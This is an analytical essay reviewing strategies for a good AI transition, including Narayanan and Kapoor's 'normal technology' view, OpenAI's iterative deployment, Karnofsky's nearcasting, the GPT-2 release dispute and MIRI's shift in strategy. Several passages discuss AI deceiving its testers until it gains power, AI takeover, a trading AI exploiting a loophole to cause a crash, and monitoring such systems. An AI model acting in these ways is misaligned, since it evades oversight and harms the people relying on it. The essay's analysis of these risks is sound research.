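Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the fullest recent defence of success as a process with no end state, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that it will change society in the same gradual ways as earlier tools. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

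"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. Each takes time, so a sudden improvement in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to rebuild them around production lines and change how people worked. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are two years old, but the argument is about how quickly organisations change, and better models don't by themselves make a hospital or a court reorganise faster.

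Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI, in which more and more human work consists of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, but they don't say what comes afterwards. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution couldn't have predicted electricity or computers, though they could usefully have thought about an industrial world. They add that because they reject a fast takeoff, they see no need to look further ahead. Their case for not describing an end state therefore depends partly on that forecast, and it is weaker for anyone who expects a fast takeoff.

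The forecast also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the fear of misaligned AI. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. Organisations test a system in minor jobs before they use it for important ones, so one that takes orders too literally should fail early. A system that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave could pass these tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception and rely on further layers of defence. These are good reasons to work on the problem, but they don't show that people will catch the deception in time.

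For risks that people can't foresee, the essay recommends resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of society, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research funding, technical expertise in government and transparency rules
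- defences that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and its regulation more widely, through open model releases, competition and several regulators instead of one

Resilience contrasts with nonproliferation, which restricts powerful AI to a few organisations. Nonproliferation creates a single point of failure. If a model leaks or training becomes cheap, a society that relied on restrictions has no other defences ready. In a resilient society, defenders have already secured the places where an attack would happen, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or filtering fraudulent email.

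The last group of measures fits badly with a strategy of correctable steps, because once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one ever appeared. They would proceed cautiously and stay ready to change course. But a government can change its policy only for future releases, so open release is among the least reversible steps in their programme.

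### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed since

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion essay published in September 2025, corrects readers who took "normal" to mean predictable. It anticipates that AI's effects will be unforeseeable, and therefore calls for policymakers to react nimbly instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". It also extends the argument for resilience from catastrophic risks to more diffuse ones.

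Their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, makes a more important distinction, between the speed of economic change and the risk of misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view that economic change would be slow, but not their relative calm about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied that these had always been separate arguments. Employers need years to reorganise around AI, but attackers can use it without reorganising anything, so slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse. That risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society has prepared.

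Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of computer security. For years, freely available programs have found software vulnerabilities on a scale no human can match. Defenders, who know their own systems best, made these programs standard tools, and governments didn't have to ban them. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the adjustment was painful, as teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites, and "we don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default". Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can gain a little time at most, and that people should use it to improve defences.

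The same essay contains perhaps the best argument against its programme. Resilience requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this and has done little so far. An order restricting a few companies is easier to issue. They would still rather repair normal policymaking, because society will need it for every later technology too. But the risk will fall only if governments do what they recommend.

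In his July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the whole framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He takes that possibility seriously, though he doesn't think any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everybody out of work. He told Yascha Mounk in the 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that he still expects the large effects to take decades.

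Their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), announced a research organisation called STABL in November 2026. They now say that resilience "must become central" and that existing institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the wish to preserve present institutions as they are. They also plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, as an early warning of self-improvement. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced in the first tests, though Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, a list of their essays, describe this as early evidence from two case studies. The tests track the one development that Narayanan says could overturn their framework, and treating success as a continuing process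 should include checking assumptions in this way.

### OpenAI's principle and the release loop

OpenAI, which builds AI systems, also supports the process view. In 2025 its *How we think about safety and alignment* rejected "working backward from hypothetical end states" in favour of incremental steps with continuous measurement and testing. The company said it had been cautious about the language model GPT-2 because it then pictured artificial general intelligence as a single moment, but had come to see it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In such a series, developers can learn from the present system how to make the next one safe, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment. OpenAI earns money by releasing models, so it has a financial interest in the theory that releases improve safety, though that doesn't make the theory wrong.

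The loop starts before release. Developers test a model during and after training, often for a particular threat, and use the results to decide who gets it first. OpenAI says that if the risks look high, it may keep the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users or a constrained environment, or release only something the model has made, such as a software tool. A limited release exposes fewer people to failures the tests missed.

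Small releases also reveal less. Suppose each conversation has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous failure. The chance of seeing at least one failure in N conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^N. That is about 10 percent for a trial with 10,000 conversations, and it takes about 300,000 conversations to reach 95 percent. This is the basic case for learning from real use, and why a small trial with no failures doesn't justify release to everyone.

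Next, the developer monitors what people do with the model and what the model does for them. Somebody has to recognise failures and find their causes. Narayanan and Kapoor show why this matters with the example of a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The test data included these prescriptions, but in hospitals the tool was supposed to warn doctors before they acted, when that information didn't yet exist.

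Once developers understand a failure, they can turn it into a test that later versions must pass, or add a safeguard such as retraining the model, blocking certain requests or limiting how people use it. They then release the model more widely. The larger and more varied group of users will find failures that the first group didn't, and the loop begins again.

Microsoft went through most of these steps in 2023 with its Bing chatbot, also called Sydney. It opened the chatbot to people on a waiting list. Sydney became erratic in long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a handful of turns. Microsoft capped conversations at five turns and then raised the cap in stages. The failure was obvious, the harm was small and the fix took days, so this was about as easy a case for the loop as there could be.

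Self-driving cars improved through a feedback loop at a speed more typical of dangerous work. Better technology let companies drive in more realistic conditions, which gave them better data, which improved the technology. This took more than two decades because safety limited how far they could expand each round. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, completed a comparable loop in hours because losing a chess game is harmless.

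Governments can correct errors in a similar way. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. OpenAI says that gradual releases give society time to adapt and help the developer learn. It also admits that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later models trained differently. Correcting errors in time therefore depends partly on how much successive systems have in common.

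### Three claims that need separate evidence

Supporters of the process view often combine a forecast, a claim about knowledge and a judgement about method. The forecast is that outcomes will in fact emerge gradually. The claim about knowledge is that nobody can specify an end state well enough to plan from it. The judgement is that correctable steps would be better even if somebody could. All three appear in OpenAI's statement, and they are easy to mistake for one position. But each can be true while the other two are false:

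| Case | Outcome emerges gradually | End state too unclear to plan from | Correctable steps are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide accumulates towards an agreed ceiling | Yes | No | No |
| One irreversible act leads suddenly into unknown conditions | No | Yes | No |
| Doctors test a drug that may cause sudden reactions | No | No | Yes |

Carbon dioxide builds up slowly, and a government can set a numerical ceiling for it. But the gas stays in the air for centuries and warming lags behind it, so a government that waits to see the damage before each new cut will overshoot. When nobody can describe the goal and the first step can't be undone, working in steps doesn't help. In a drug trial, everybody agrees that the aim is to cure the disease safely, and a bad reaction may come within minutes, but doctors still start by giving low doses to a few volunteers.

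People in the AI debate also accept some of these claims without the rest. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that AI therefore belongs with past technologies. The essay on smooth takeoff went further, describing a gentle start followed by a fatal competition among digital minds. LawAI, a legal research group, concludes that governments should keep their options open, but it does not assume that change will be slow. It thinks AI could bring a transition as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that what such AI systems will do is profoundly uncertain.

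Even those who expect gradual outcomes disagree about the pace. OpenAI expected the transformative effects to begin within a few years, while Narayanan speaks of decades. An institution that needs ten years to adapt could do so in time under his forecast but might not under OpenAI's, so a forecast of gradual change is of little use without a timescale.

Whether people can specify an end state depends on how much detail it must contain. Katzke and Bullock could reply that they don't need to foresee the machines of 2100. They require only that risk be negligible and that humanity keep its options open, and both conditions make sense today. Lindblom would probably have answered that people can agree on such a goal because it leaves out what they disagree about, such as how much freedom or wealth to give up for safety. Katzke and Bullock's own results partly support him, because their criteria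 didn't select among a moratorium, an AI Leviathan and defensive acceleration, which would create very different worlds. A minimal end state can usefully rule out some plans, but it doesn't determine which of the others to follow.

The judgement about correctable steps is the most useful of the three in practice, because it survives if the other two turn out to be wrong. It needs only some doubt about the means. Suppose everybody agrees on an end state, and the best plan for reaching it has an 80 percent chance of working. If people commit to the plan at once, its expected value is 0.8, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If they go in stages, suppose the delay costs them 10 percent of the value, and the extra time adds a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. In return, they find and fix a share q of the faults that would have ruined the plan. The expected value is then

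0.9 × 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2q).

If they catch every fault, going in stages is worth about 0.86, which is better than committing at once. The two options are equal if they catch about 68 percent. If they catch only half, going in stages is worth about 0.77, and committing at once is better. The numbers are invented, but the comparison shows that supporters of a continuing process for AI must establish both that people will find most of the serious faults while they can still fix them and that waiting won't be too dangerous.

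## Positions that keep a destination but plan only the next stage

Some writers on AI strategy keep a distant goal but plan only as far as an intermediate stage. They describe that stage, explain why people would be better placed once they reached it, and leave the rest of the planning to whoever gets there.

### Intermediate conditions as goals

The philosopher William MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He contrasts aiming for viatopia with two other attitudes in *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it. MacAskill expects later generations to find any such design abhorrent, just as most old utopias look dystopian now. Protopians, a word he takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly,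 solve the most urgent problems one at a time, much as Lindblom's officials do. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough if superintelligence brings many huge problems at once, because people will need some way to rank them when deciding, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to improve security and coordination.

MacAskill points out that people lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they still know to climb to higher ground and look around. The political philosopher John Rawls described "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever their other goals are. MacAskill suggests that societies also have primary goods, and lists material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society steer, such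 as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values and letting better arguments win over time. He calls the list provisional.

One reader asked when a viatopian and a protopian would act differently, since protopians already want most of what is on MacAskill's list. They would probably differ mainly when the goods on the list conflict, as in his example of choosing between quick cures and slower, safer development. But the list doesn't rank the goods, so it is little help in those cases.

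In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "waystation" for any intermediate milestone that can serve as a goal for present planning. His examples include a worldwide pause in frontier AI development, AI systems that do alignment research (a version of Dai's Research Assistant), and human brains emulated on computers. He says a good waystation makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there.

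In Carlsmith's model of what makes the path easier, each developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation identifies its limit, and capability restraint keeps developers from exceeding that limit. A pause is a waystation because it supplies restraint, while automated alignment researchers are one because they supply safety progress.

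In this model, Carlsmith has put off choosing a route but still ranks the outcomes. He prefers "victory," which means getting the main benefits of superintelligence without losing control of it. If necessary, he would accept "costly non-failure," which means keeping control but giving up some of those benefits.

### Planning as if the technology were nearly here

Ten years after defending tool AI, Karnofsky proposed another way to shorten the plan, which he called nearcasting (*AI strategy nearcasting*, 2022). It means answering strategic questions as if transformative AI, which could greatly speed up science and technology, arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. He was trying to decide what to fund, and had found that actions that would help under one theory of the future would do harm under another. He adapted the word from "nowcasting", in which election analysts estimate who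 would win if people voted today.

Karnofsky's nearcast follows an imaginary company called Magma. Its leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year, by training a model on many tasks and rewarding the behaviour that human judges approve of. Magma can hold back a system for 6 to 24 months for safety's sake without expecting a competitor to release a similar, less safe one. Strategists can then ask what Magma should test, what it should deploy and what it should ask a monitoring agency to do. He also hoped that people would repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how the answers changed.

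He acknowledged that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. His scenario also implies a fast takeoff, because it puts transformative AI a year away in a world that has hardly changed, and he thought the real takeoff would be slower. He used the scenario anyway because one high-stakes decision is easier to picture than twenty smaller ones in a year.

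Karnofsky then used nearcasting to describe how things might go well. In "Success without dignity" he gave humanity more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover, even if the field working on existential risk from misaligned AI stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. The title is a reply to Yudkowsky, who expected humanity to fail and thought it could at least do so with dignity.

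His account has two stages. In the first, developers build AI of roughly human ability that is safe enough to use. This might be easy if human judges reward the right behaviour accurately, if models naturally learn to "do what the supervisor is hoping for", and if training checks each step and not just the final result. Developers could also train AI watchdogs to argue that other systems are dangerous, attack their own models to expose hidden faults, and train models partly on their internal states.

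The second stage is to stop anyone from releasing something uncontrollable. Safe AI workers would now contribute greatly to safety research, but also to research that makes AI more powerful. Karnofsky saw three ways this stage might go well. Somebody might find a cheap alignment method that also works for stronger systems. A convincing demonstration of danger might persuade governments to impose strict standards and monitoring. Or AI might become so good at fixing security holes that people could contain even extremely capable systems. Aligned systems would then greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and people could use that advantage to keep it that way.

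Karnofsky said that he was sketching things that could work, that many readers would find the picture vague and wishful, and that it covered only the risk of AI takeover. He considered three objections and thought each less than 50 percent likely to be right. The first is that AI may become far stronger than its supervisors before they have any aligned human-level systems to help them. The second is that human-level ability may itself bring ambitious, misaligned aims. The third is that a few misaligned systems may be able to cause a catastrophe however many aligned ones oppose them. If each objection had a 45 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were wrong would be about 17 percent. That is consistent with his estimate but not comforting, and he said that he didn't want anyone to relax.

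Some of his premises are already out of date. He was reassured that developers trained the best models mostly by having them predict text, with very little reinforcement learning. He guessed that this would get worse, and it has. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning, much of it based on results. Magma's long lead also looks doubtful now that several companies take turns having the best model. He hoped for roughly this kind of learning, but it only helps people who redo the exercise.

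*Which questions can't we punt?* extends the idea to research. It recommends that strategists work on decisions people must make before AI greatly increases the capacity for strategic research, and postpone the rest. It defines this early period as lasting until shortly after that capacity reaches 100 times its present level, perhaps in five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. It would postpone the question of how to divide up galaxies and most work on laws for living alongside superintelligence, but not choices that are hard to reverse. It also advises against planning past a "foresight horizon", because reasoning backwards through several unfamiliar eras is unlikely to give trustworthy answers.

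All this depends on AI being able to help with strategic research before the decisions have to be made. In a discussion of the proposal, one participant suggested that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have expected far more thinking about space to happen before anyone reached the Moon. But strategic research might be among the last things AI learns to do well, in which case people would have postponed questions that they still had to answer without its help. Even according to the proposal, nobody knows the order in which AI will develop these abilities.

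### Success told as a path

Dai's table listed the conditions each success story needs, but not what happens first or why anybody acts. In *What success looks like* (2022), Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues instead wrote six short narratives, judged how plausible each one is, and listed "catalysts" that would make it more likely.

In one narrative, a finance company's AI exploits a loophole and causes an unprecedented stock market crash. Hundreds of millions of people lose their jobs in the recession that follows. Safety advocates use the public anger to win strict vetting of powerful systems, which slows development. More money and talent go into alignment research, which produces better solutions. The narrative is modelled on nuclear power, which governments regulated heavily after several accidents. Its catalysts include lobbying, auditing firms and tests for dangerous behaviour, which people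 can prepare beforehand. Its weakness is that it depends on an accident that nobody can arrange, one bad enough to change the law but not so bad that recovery is impossible.

In another narrative, the first transformative system happens, by luck, to follow its operators' intentions quite well, though nobody knew how to ensure this. A table might list the safety work as easy, but the operators still have to agree to use the system to find reliable alignment methods, and governments and companies then have to enforce them. Hobbhahn and colleagues think the scenario is unlikely because it needs both the luck and a successful strategy afterwards.

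Nora Ammann's "Gradual paths to collective flourishing" (2026), co-drafted with the AI model Claude, describes one path in more detail. She wants to avoid two opposite failures: a single actor seizing control, and competition eroding everything people value. She assumes that progress stays fairly continuous and that nobody gains a decisive lead for at least a few more years.

Her proposal relies on AI making agreements easier to reach. Many bargains that would leave someone better off and nobody worse off never happen because it is too hard to find the right parties, establish the facts, negotiate and check that everyone complies. AI could help, for instance by negotiating on a person's behalf or by verifying a promise without revealing secrets. Coalitions of people and AI systems would then reach more agreements and spend part of the gains on defences, such as screening DNA orders and securing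 software. Safer and richer coalitions attract more members, which gives them more to invest. The order matters, so she would build the tools for shared knowledge and coordination early.

Ammann admits that such bargains favour those who start with more. If Alice has two units, Bob has one and both double every year, she says, one can also describe Bob as having what Alice had a year earlier. That description works for medicine or housing but not for influence, because Alice always has twice as much to bid with. If Bob's holdings grow by a factor of only 1.9 a year, Alice has more than five times as much after 20 years.

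The larger difficulty is that the path depends on defence being reasonably cheap compared with attack. If it isn't, Ammann writes, there may not be much anyone can do. Carlsmith complains about approaches that amount to "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die", and Ammann's comes close. One reply in the discussion was that people might still manage if they could prove they were building only defences, since they could then spend far more on them without alarming their neighbours. If attack is too cheap even for that, they would have to restrain the technology together or empower a central authority to do it.

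### Plans with conditions attached

A single path fails if its assumptions are wrong. The obvious remedy is to write several paths, as Katzke and Bullock suggested in their essay for Convergence Analysis. Each scenario would have its own end state and strategy, but every strategy would aim at existential security.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will there is. With strong international cooperation, people get about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. If only the American government acts, they get one to three years. If the effort depends on a leading company, the company spends its lead of two to nine months on alignment and then hands the work over to AI, perhaps in a makeshift way. If hardly anyone in charge is interested, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.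 AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its own "Plan A" as a dated scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this scenario but does not predict it.

Conditional plans are useful only if people can tell in time which condition holds. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* distinguishes a world where AI research accelerates while little else changes from one where AI transforms the economy first. Automating safety research seems especially urgent in the first world. In the second, governments may already be struggling to keep up with industry by the time anyone can build AGI. Nobody yet knows which is coming, so planners have to prepare for both with the same people and money.

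Preparations can also interfere with one another. A company that expects to rely on its own lead has reason to extend it, but a longer lead may alarm other countries and make the ten-year agreement harder to reach. Writing both plans down makes this conflict easier to notice but doesn't remove it.

### How to recognise a good waystation

People who haven't chosen a destination may still be able to tell that a waystation brings them closer to it, because some conditions help whichever destination they later prefer. If one waystation would give them at least as good a chance of reaching every acceptable destination as another would, they should prefer the first, however they rank the destinations.

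*What Success Might Look Like* describes a destination but deliberately not how to reach it. It imagines superintelligent systems whose goals people can keep revising. If somebody later found a perfect fixed set of values, people could still adopt it, whereas a machine with fixed values might never let them go back. Revisable goals therefore keep both options open, as reversible choices often do, provided that people can keep control. In the story, keeping control takes constant effort from many humans, and the system eventually fails if they all stop trying.

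Better collective judgement is useful for a similar reason. People who understand the risks and can settle disputes peacefully are more likely to choose well among their remaining options. But these criteria can conflict. MacAskill wants to keep a wide variety of futures possible, and he also wants the arrangements that protect this variety to be hard to overturn. Making them stable closes off some futures, and somebody has to decide which ones.

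The answer fails altogether when two waystations preserve different options. Take two possible destinations, a world that never builds superintelligence and a world that builds it safely. The table gives invented chances of reaching each from three starting points, if people decide that they want it:

| Starting point | No superintelligence | Safe superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| International pause | 60% | 30% |
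| Automated alignment researchers | 20% | 60% |
| Unrestrained race | 10% | 20% |

Both waystations are better than the race for reaching either destination, so people can reject the race without ranking the destinations. Choosing between the pause and the researchers does depend on which destination people will want, because a pause might become a permanent ban, while systems able to do alignment research would be hard to abandon once people had them. Let q be the chance that people will decide, after reflection, that they want a world without superintelligence. Their chance of getting what they want is 0.3 + 0.3q with the pause and 0.6 − 0.4q with the researchers, so the pause is better only if q is above about 43 percent. People can put off the final choice, but they need some estimate of how it will go to choose between the waystations.

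They also cannot simply leave that estimate to later reflection, because the waystation may change what people want. People who have lived for years with helpful AI researchers may view superintelligence more favorably than people who have spent those years enforcing a ban.

Taking steps in sequence sometimes helps. Carlsmith understands MIRI's leaders to favour a pause first and enhanced human researchers afterwards. A pause could also give people time to build automated researchers carefully. That works if the countries that agreed to the pause later allow the research, but many of them might regard it as what they had agreed to stop.

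In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues say that the policy objectives people should pursue depend greatly on how they think the whole transition could succeed. Katzke and Bullock accept that some measures help one theory of victory at the expense of others. If few or no measures help several theories at once, they would consider going "all in" on a single theory or a small compatible group, which would require people to rank the destinations after all.

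## Did the scenarios mislead strategy?

Ranking end states matters only if people act on the ranking. Critics of the success stories assume that researchers used the stories, that the stories changed what researchers did, and that the change was a mistake. Someone who is 70 percent sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only about 34 percent sure of all three. Mistakes are easy to find in hindsight, but the stories may not have caused them.

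### What researchers used the stories for

People discussing Dai's 2019 post disagreed about how much the stories influenced research. One commenter thought the field was still so young that most technical work could contribute to most of the stories. The commenter wrote that researchers were still learning the basics and should work on AI safety in general until they found something usable. Only a few topics seemed less relevant to a particular story. For example, satisficers, which are systems that aim for a good enough result instead of the best one, seemed of little use for building a sovereign.

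Dai partly accepted this but replied that a lot of research seemed to be motivated by some stories much more than by others. His example was work on safe oracles, which he thought came mainly from the Pivotal Tool story. He was well placed to judge, but he was guessing at other people's motives and named nobody who would have worked on something else without that story. His post lists an oracle as one form a Research Assistant could take, so an oracle researcher who stopped believing in pivotal acts could have continued the same work for a different reason.

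Shah is a better example of someone using a success story. In a post about learning human preferences from the state of the world, he wrote that if he had to name one concrete path to a good future, it would be his norm-following one. He added that learning preferences this way could be a crucial part of giving AI systems common sense. This connects his research to the story, but he could have written the same thing if he had chosen the technique for other reasons and found a purpose for it later. A researcher who gave up a story and then changed projects would be better evidence.

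Other readers wanted the field to think about success stories more. One was surprised that Dai's post had drawn so few comments and so little further research, and thought someone should expand it into a book or a website. Another said that researchers need some picture of what alignment is "for" to tell which directions look promising. If researchers seldom asked what their work was for, the stories can't have influenced them much, which weakens the critics' argument. But the older stories had spread through Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's writing long before Dai listed them, so the lack of comments on his post is only weak evidence about their influence.

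### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI has come closest to admitting that a picture of the future misled it. In its 2025 statement, it said it had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it then viewed AGI as a single moment. It reasoned that if AGI arrived that way, developers could only practise for the moment, by treating current systems with more caution than they seemed to need.

Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in that decision and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He said that none of the caution depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he called "100% consistent" with its current philosophy of iterative deployment.

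OpenAI's statements at the time mostly support him. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would hold back the full GPT-2 model and publish one less than a tenth of the size. It was worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and phishing messages. None of these ordinary kinds of misuse requires a sudden leap to AGI. In May, OpenAI released a larger version and gave two still larger ones to partners who were preparing to counter misuse. It said it had considered how easily people could get coherent text from the model, how soon others might build something similar, and what evidence there was of actual use. In August, OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the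 latest version changed its mind, and it later released the full model.

Still, "100%" is too high. In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it didn't announce a staged release until May. It also called its decision an experiment, which might help the field develop rules for publishing more dangerous work later. So OpenAI was to some extent practising for the future, as it said in 2025. But people can practise for a danger they expect to grow gradually, so this doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI expected a sudden one.

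Neither side is neutral. Brundage helped write both the February announcement and the May update, so he knows the reasons better than most people but has a reputation to defend. OpenAI sells access to its models, and Brundage feared that its new account would require people to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before delaying a release. The company also seems to have changed its wording. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version that called the caution "disproportionate" and said OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The current version says "outsized" and "initially didn't release", which is closer to what happened.

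It is also doubtful that withholding GPT-2 was a mistake. thezvi argues that the worries look silly only in hindsight, since nobody knew what people would do with the model, and that OpenAI found out while it could still change course. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the announcement. Clark compares the decision to trading in a financial market, where people may be right about what will happen but are seldom right about when. Willison adds that by 2024 anybody could train a model of that class for about $20. If OpenAI made an error, it may have been about timing. The view it later blamed was also a forecast of how AGI would arrive, not a description of a good outcome.

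### The neglect of slowing down

In December 2022 Katja Grace, whose reading group had worked through Bostrom's book, accused the field of ignoring an obvious option, slowing AI down. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) caricatured the field's history as a conversation. Some people want to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness before anyone builds a deadly one. They work on it for a decade and a half and then give up. When others ask whether somebody should try to stop the deadly one, they answer that this would mean coordinating a great many people, and that they aren't that delusional.

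She objected to a double standard in which people responded to enormous difficulties in alignment research by trying harder, but dropped the subject of slowing AI down when they met difficulties there. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering, for reasons of safety or ethics. Countries with quite different cultures have often adopted similar limits without a treaty.

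One reason people gave for not slowing down was that somebody less careful would win the race. Grace answered with a simple game. Two sides each choose whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other's 10 units, unless the AI destroys everything, in which case both sides lose 10. With a 50 percent chance of destruction whenever anybody builds, one side's expected payoffs are:

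| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | −6 | −1 |
| It holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start building. If the chance of destruction is p, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is better than holding back only if p is below 45 percent. Against a rival who builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so building is better if p is below 90 percent. A side should therefore always race if p is below 45 percent, never race if p is above 90 percent, and match its rival if p is in between. Grace invented the payoffs and said that the real thresholds would be different. She wanted to show that nobody should assume they are in an arms race without working it out.

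This matters for the success stories because the Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool both need one project to get far ahead. Such a project looks necessary if everyone else will build AI anyway, but reckless if they might agree to stop. Grace's caricature supports the critics on this point, because the people in it overlook a policy while pursuing a particular ending.

But people could have had most of the motives she reports without any success story in mind. Some were friends with the researchers whose work they would have had to obstruct. Others disliked sounding like Luddites, or hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives. Some heard "slow down" and immediately thought of sabotage or terrorism rather than lobbying laboratories for shared rules. She also suspected something close to a taboo.

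Three years earlier, Dai's list had also included slowing down, in the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story. If the field neglected that option, perhaps it was because strong global coordination looked harder to achieve than anything the other stories required. The strongest objection one can make is that people paid attention to the wrong stories.

Grace acknowledged that she had seen the field through "a one-person window" and that things might have been different in Washington or elsewhere in Berkeley. She also acknowledged that people had thought seriously about coordinating a slowdown later, and about moving money and effort from dangerous research to safer work. But she found that work on slowing AI down immediately, and under that name, was missing. She did not establish that this neglect did harm. She thought some slowdown was probably a good idea but could "go either way" on any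 particular measure. She conceded, for example, that faster progress now might make later progress smoother, which could be safer.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI comes closest to the case of a researcher who gave up a story and then changed projects. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced the change in January 2024, but it had taken several years. Bourgon (2024) recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI moved its main effort to a new, engineering-heavy kind of alignment research in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this push had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) says that it began to reduce its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to public communication and governance in 2023.

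Bourgon gave two reasons for the turn. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also gained some hope that governments would act. Yudkowsky's *Time* article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum on AI by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday was. Bourgon still considered the new policy work very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan he knew of.

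MIRI changed its work when it stopped believing in a route to success, which is good evidence that its beliefs about success had guided it. It is harder to say whether those beliefs misled it. MIRI now says that alignment research, including its own, went far too slowly to prevent disaster, but this doesn't show that betting on the research was unreasonable. Until 2023, MIRI thought a technical solution was more promising than an international agreement, despite how little technical progress anyone was making, because the obstacles to an agreement seemed so obvious. If politicians would have ignored a campaign in 2013, MIRI lost little by not running one. Grace had never had trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, which suggests that MIRI might have found an audience earlier, but public sympathy would not necessarily have led governments to sign a treaty.

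MIRI also kept more or less the same end state as its goal when it changed its strategy. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want people at their present level of intelligence to stop attempting alignment. They would first make humans smarter, for instance by copying minds into computers, and leave the problem to the smarter humans. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI hoped for agreements that would halt frontier development long enough to find "some realistic path forward". This is close to Dai's Interim story and to what Carlsmith calls a waystation.

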